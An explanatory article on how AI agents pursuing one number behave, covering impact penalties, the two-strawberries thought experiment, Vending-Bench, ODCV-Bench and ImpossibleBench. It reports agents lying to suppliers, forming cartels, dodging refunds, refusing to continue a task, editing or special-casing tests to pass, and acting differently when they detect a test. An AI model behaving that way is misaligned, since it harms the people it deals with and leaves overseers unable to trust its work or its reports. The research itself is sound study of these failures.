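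These results are encouraging for such a short rule, but the tests used simple worlds in which the researchers knew what damage to look for. AUP also measures only what the agent can do. A robot that wakes a sleeping person loses no abilities, so it may not be penalized. Designers also have to tune λ, because the agent does nothing if it is too high and the penalty has little effect if it is too low. Stuart Armstrong has described a more serious loophole, in which an agent could build a second agent that pursues the goal without any penalty but restrains the first one whenever necessary to keep its measured abilities the same.

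### Two strawberries and nothing else

Yudkowsky has proposed a test case that combines these problems. An AI system has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, on a plate and then do nothing else. The goal is short and its intended result is small, but no known technique can achieve it. The agent would probably have to invent new biotechnology, so it would need abilities that could also do enormous harm.

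Checking the result could use unlimited resources, as with the paperclips. If a strawberry's cells are about a tenth of a millimetre across, a strawberry of 20 cubic centimetres has around 20 million of them. Even if the agent's process gets only one cell in ten million wrong, the agent should expect about two mismatched cells. It could then build better microscopes, and later check the microscopes too. A threshold on the probability of success would let the agent stop, but wouldn't prevent it from taking over every laboratory on Earth first.

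An agent can't obey "nothing else" literally, because it has to use electricity, warm the air and move materials, and somebody will see the strawberries. The phrase has to allow these changes but forbid others, such as releasing modified cells into a river. That distinction depends on what people care about, so the complexity of value is a problem here too.

An impact penalty supplies some of this, but its baseline matters too. If the agent compares the world with one in which it never acted, it has a reason to stop scientists from learning how it made the strawberries, because they wouldn't have known in that world. If it compares each step with doing nothing for one step, it may leave its new laboratory running after the strawberries are on the plate, because switching it off would be doing something else. The designers therefore have to decide whether "nothing else" includes cleaning up.

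## What do agents do when told to maximise one number?

The two strawberries are a thought experiment, but researchers also give real AI agents a short goal and record what else the agents do while pursuing it. In one series of tests, the company Andon Labs puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine and asks it to make as much money as it can.

### A vending machine and $500

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the first version. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a vending machine with twelve slots. It can email suppliers, search the web, check its stock and balance, and store notes in three kinds of database. To fill the slots, set prices or collect the cash, it sends written instructions to a second AI agent, which stands in for a human worker or a robot. Each tool use moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and the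 agent can also skip to the next day. The run ends early if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies. It also sets each product's reference price, its daily sales at that price, and how fast sales fall as the price rises. The simulator then adjusts sales for the weather, the month and the day of the week.

Suppose ten people a day buy a can at the reference price of $2, and each 1% increase in price loses 2% of those sales. If a can costs the agent $1, the most profitable price is $2 and the profit is $10 a day. If a supplier cuts its price to 60 cents, the most profitable price falls to $1.80, twelve people buy, and the profit rises to $14.40. The 40-cent discount raises the profit by 44%, so the agent has a strong reason to bargain.

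Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version that lasts a full simulated year. Suppliers may quote absurd prices, send something other than what they promised, or go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The agent's main goal, given in one sentence of its instructions, is to maximise its profits and bank balance within the year.

They also specify that only the final bank balance counts. In the first version, the score included unsold stock at cost price, so an agent with $300 of stock on the last day would have scored $300 for it. Unsold stock now scores nothing, so the agent should stop buying in time to sell what it has.

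In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents each run a machine at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score.

### Breakdowns in early 2025

Each part of the job is easy, but the models of early 2025 often failed to keep doing the whole job. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who did the task for five hours. But Sonnet sold no items in its worst run.

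Many failures began with a small mistake about deliveries. The supplier's email gave an arrival date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had come. When the second agent couldn't find them, the first could have checked again later, but in Sonnet's shortest run it declared the business closed. It then noticed that it was still paying the $2 fee, reported this to the FBI as a financial crime, and refused to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. An o3-mini agent started typing out the names of its tools instead of using them, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

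The results do not support the idea that the agents broke down because their memory filled up. Each could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, plus whatever it looked up in its notes. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after this window had filled up, and Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, though nine averages of five runs each are a small sample. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini a window of 60,000 tokens, it did worse than with 10,000.

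Removing the daily fee didn't increase GPT-4o mini's sales either. The goal was the same and the task was easier, but without the fee the agent seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

### Higher scores

Newer models rarely fail this way. On Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $8,018, Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. Andon Labs's linear fit to the record scores rises by $822 a month. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by bargaining or changing suppliers. This is consistent with the growth in the time horizons that METR measures. Models still have plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times the best of these scores.

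Agents have more trouble with a larger business. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, put one agent in charge of 20 machines for 180 simulated days, with a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan. They based customer demand on the sales records of 99 real machines. Orders take three days to arrive, every visit to a machine costs 35 yuan, and selling an expired product brings a fine of 1,000 yuan. The goal is again to maximise one number:

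final net assets = cash + the sum, over all products, of (unit cost × unexpired units).

Four of the five models tested did worse than a program that follows fixed stock-control rules. The agents had trouble turning what they learned from sales into better rules of their own. They also improved on individual measures, but stock and visiting costs cancelled out those gains.

### Lies, cartels and refunds

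As the scores rose, Andon Labs began to report how the agents made their money. Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought only from them, ordering more than 500 units a month. It had been buying from others too, and the claim got it a 40% discount, according to Claude World, a site that summarises Andon Labs' findings. Inc. reports that the agent also invented lower quotes from competing distributors. It avoided paying refunds and later listed this among its successful strategies. In the Arena, it organised a cartel, an agreement among sellers to keep their prices up.

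Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, behaved much better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no lies to suppliers and less price-fixing, though the agent once agreed to a price rise of about 34% while describing it as collusion. It also earned much less than earlier Opus models, mostly for reasons other than honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, accepted prices about twice as high, and often left its machine mostly empty.

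Collusion returned in June with Claude Fable 5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did, but Fable 5 still finished last. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a deal that could pass as "market stabilization".

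In July, Andon Labs ran six Arena games between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. After ending one agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 kept quiet about it for a week, as the Japanese news site TechFeed describes. It also set up a wholesale business that nobody had asked for, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Over the six games it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). So the winner's refunds cost it only about $109 a game. (TechRepublic links Opus 5's $11,182 to this contest, but that is its average when it ran a machine alone.)

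The same goal can lead an agent both to join a cartel and to betray it. Suppose two machines sell the can from the earlier example, each can costs them $1, and customers always choose the cheaper machine. If both charge $2, they share ten customers a day and make $5 each. If one drops its price to $1.90, it sells eleven cans and makes $9.90, while the other makes nothing. If they keep undercutting each other, both lose their profit. Each machine therefore gains from an agreement to keep prices high, but can gain more by breaking it, at least until the other responds.

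Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) tested three more models in September. None of them colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these lower figures were what it had paid. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

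| Model | Average balance when alone | Lies to suppliers | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes | Organised a cartel |
| Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | None found | Yes, but less often |
| Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | Yes | Proposed it repeatedly |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | In all six Arena games |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | Rejected it about 30 times |
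| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | None |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | None |

### How much of this comes from the goal?

All these agents had the goal of making money, but they treated suppliers, rivals and customers differently, so the goal alone doesn't determine the side effects. Arena games are the best evidence for this, because the competing models face the same customers at the same time.

The goal doesn't require lying either. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score of the models above, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied.

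But the goal and the environment matter too. Several models from different companies invented quotes from competing suppliers. Cheap stock helps almost any agent whose goal is a large balance, which fits the instrumental convergence thesis. The simulation also did little to discourage misconduct. In the July games, agents could report problems to management, but every report received the same automatic reply that it "may or may not be acted upon". In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund requests because it saw no clear penalty.

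The wording may encourage ruthlessness. Online commenters on the tests of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 quoted an instruction to "do whatever it takes" to maximise the bank balance, which many people would read as permission to bend some rules. Opus 5.5 repeatedly refused to collude, which shows that a model needn't treat such a goal as permission for everything, but not how the earlier Opus models would have behaved with a gentler instruction. The goal sentence that Andon Labs has published is also milder than the one the commenters quoted, so models tested months apart may not have received exactly the same wording.

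Each model also had few runs. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally likely to form cartels, a gap as large as 9 of 12 against 4 of 12 would turn up by chance about one time in ten. Opus 5's average balance is only $245 above that of Opus 4.7, much less than the margin Andon Labs gives for either score. The count of 11 broken agreements against two and one is more striking, but a model that makes more agreements has more to break. Fable 5, for instance, sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. This doesn't fully explain its collusion, because the share of its emails that dealt with coordination was also more than twice as high.

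### Does the agent know that it is a simulation?

An agent that recognises that it is in a simulation might conclude that its lies hurt nobody. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". People lie in some board games without being dishonest elsewhere, so an agent's dishonesty in a simulation might not carry over to a real business. But according to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has shown that AI models can tell tests from reality as reliably as people tell video games from life.

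Recognising a test can also make an agent more careful. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in November, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had recognised that it was being tested on Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the paper about how the simulator sets demand. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it ranked twelfth.

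peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect of such awareness in a different setting. The test offered the model a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra sentence explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut without the extra sentence | With it |
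|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The task stayed the same, and the extra sentence didn't forbid the shortcut. The result comes from one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if it holds more widely, good conduct in an obvious test is weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere. Anthropic's own audits raise the same problem. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company found Claude Mythos 5.2 treating the situation as a test, and letting that affect a real choice, in 43% of its audit transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

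Researchers can avoid part of this problem by testing agents in the real world. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop in an Anthropic office. The shop lost money, partly because employees goaded Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. Claude was too accommodating, the opposite of Opus 5's failing in the Arena.

In November 2026, Andon Labs started *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents invent businesses and compete to make the most profit with real money. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five businesses, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money over that time, so an agent that left the money in the bank would have won. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds,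 so this test gave the agents less room for misconduct than the simulations did. It was also too short to show how they would treat long-term suppliers or rivals.

### Goals that ask for balance

Agents in Vending-Bench are told to make as much money as possible, so the benchmark can't show whether agents also maximise when the goal is to keep something within limits. Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested this in *BioBlue* (2025). They put language models in very simple simulations described in text and numbers. In one test, a model had to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it. In others, it had to keep one or more quantities near a target, as a body does with its temperature, so too much was as bad as too little. In another, it had to build up two quantities, with each extra unit of either adding less value than the last.

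When a goal has diminishing returns on each quantity, spreading the effort usually works best. If the score is √a + √b and the agent has 100 units to divide between a and b, an even split scores about 14.1, while putting everything into one quantity scores 10.

The models often started well, but in some runs they later increased a quantity far past its target, or built up one quantity and neglected the other. They usually didn't recover. Other runs stayed on track until the end, so the models seemed to understand the task. The researchers interpret the drift as a bias towards maximising a single thing. A model might instead start to copy the pattern of its own recent actions, which would produce a similar drift without any underlying preference for large numbers. Either way, explicitly asking for balance didn't reliably produce it. These were small tests of models that are now old, and the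 steadier conduct of recent models on Vending-Bench suggests that newer ones might do better.

### Targets that conflict with rules

ODCV-Bench (Miles Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents break rules to reach a performance target. Each of its 40 scenarios has a task of several steps and a number that measures success. In one, an agent that schedules vaccine deliveries can meet its punctuality target by falsifying the drivers' rest records. Each scenario has a version in which the agent is ordered to reach the target and another in which its success only depends on the number. Comparing the two helps to separate obedience from misconduct that the agent comes up with itself.

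Across 12 models, violation rates ranged from 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 71.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, and nine of the models fell between 30% and 50%. When the researchers asked them separately, the models often judged their own actions to be unethical. The models had the same targets but broke the rules at very different rates, which supports the inference from Vending-Bench with many more scenarios. But a low rate on this test doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5's direct successor, organised a cartel and lied about its orders in Vending-Bench.

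### Tasks that no honest agent can finish

ImpossibleBench (Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, 2025) takes programming tasks that come with automatic tests and changes the tests to contradict the written description. For example, the description may require a function to return 5 while the test accepts only 6. A program that follows the description fails, so any agent that passes has cheated. The agents cheated by editing the tests, or by writing code that recognised a test and returned the answer that test accepted. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set, which was based on problems from real software projects.

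The wording of the prompt also affected how often GPT-5 cheated, but the size of the effect depended on the task. With a loose prompt, GPT-5 cheated on more than 85% of a set of short programming puzzles. A strict prompt, which told it to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, cut this to 1%. On problems from real software projects, the same change only reduced cheating from 66% to 54%. TechRepublic mentions a similar experiment, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, on AI models that manage other AI models. In that experiment, a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested.

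Giving the agent another option worked better on the software projects. When GPT-5 could flag a task for a human to look at, its cheating fell from 54% to 9%, even though the tests were still impossible to pass honestly.
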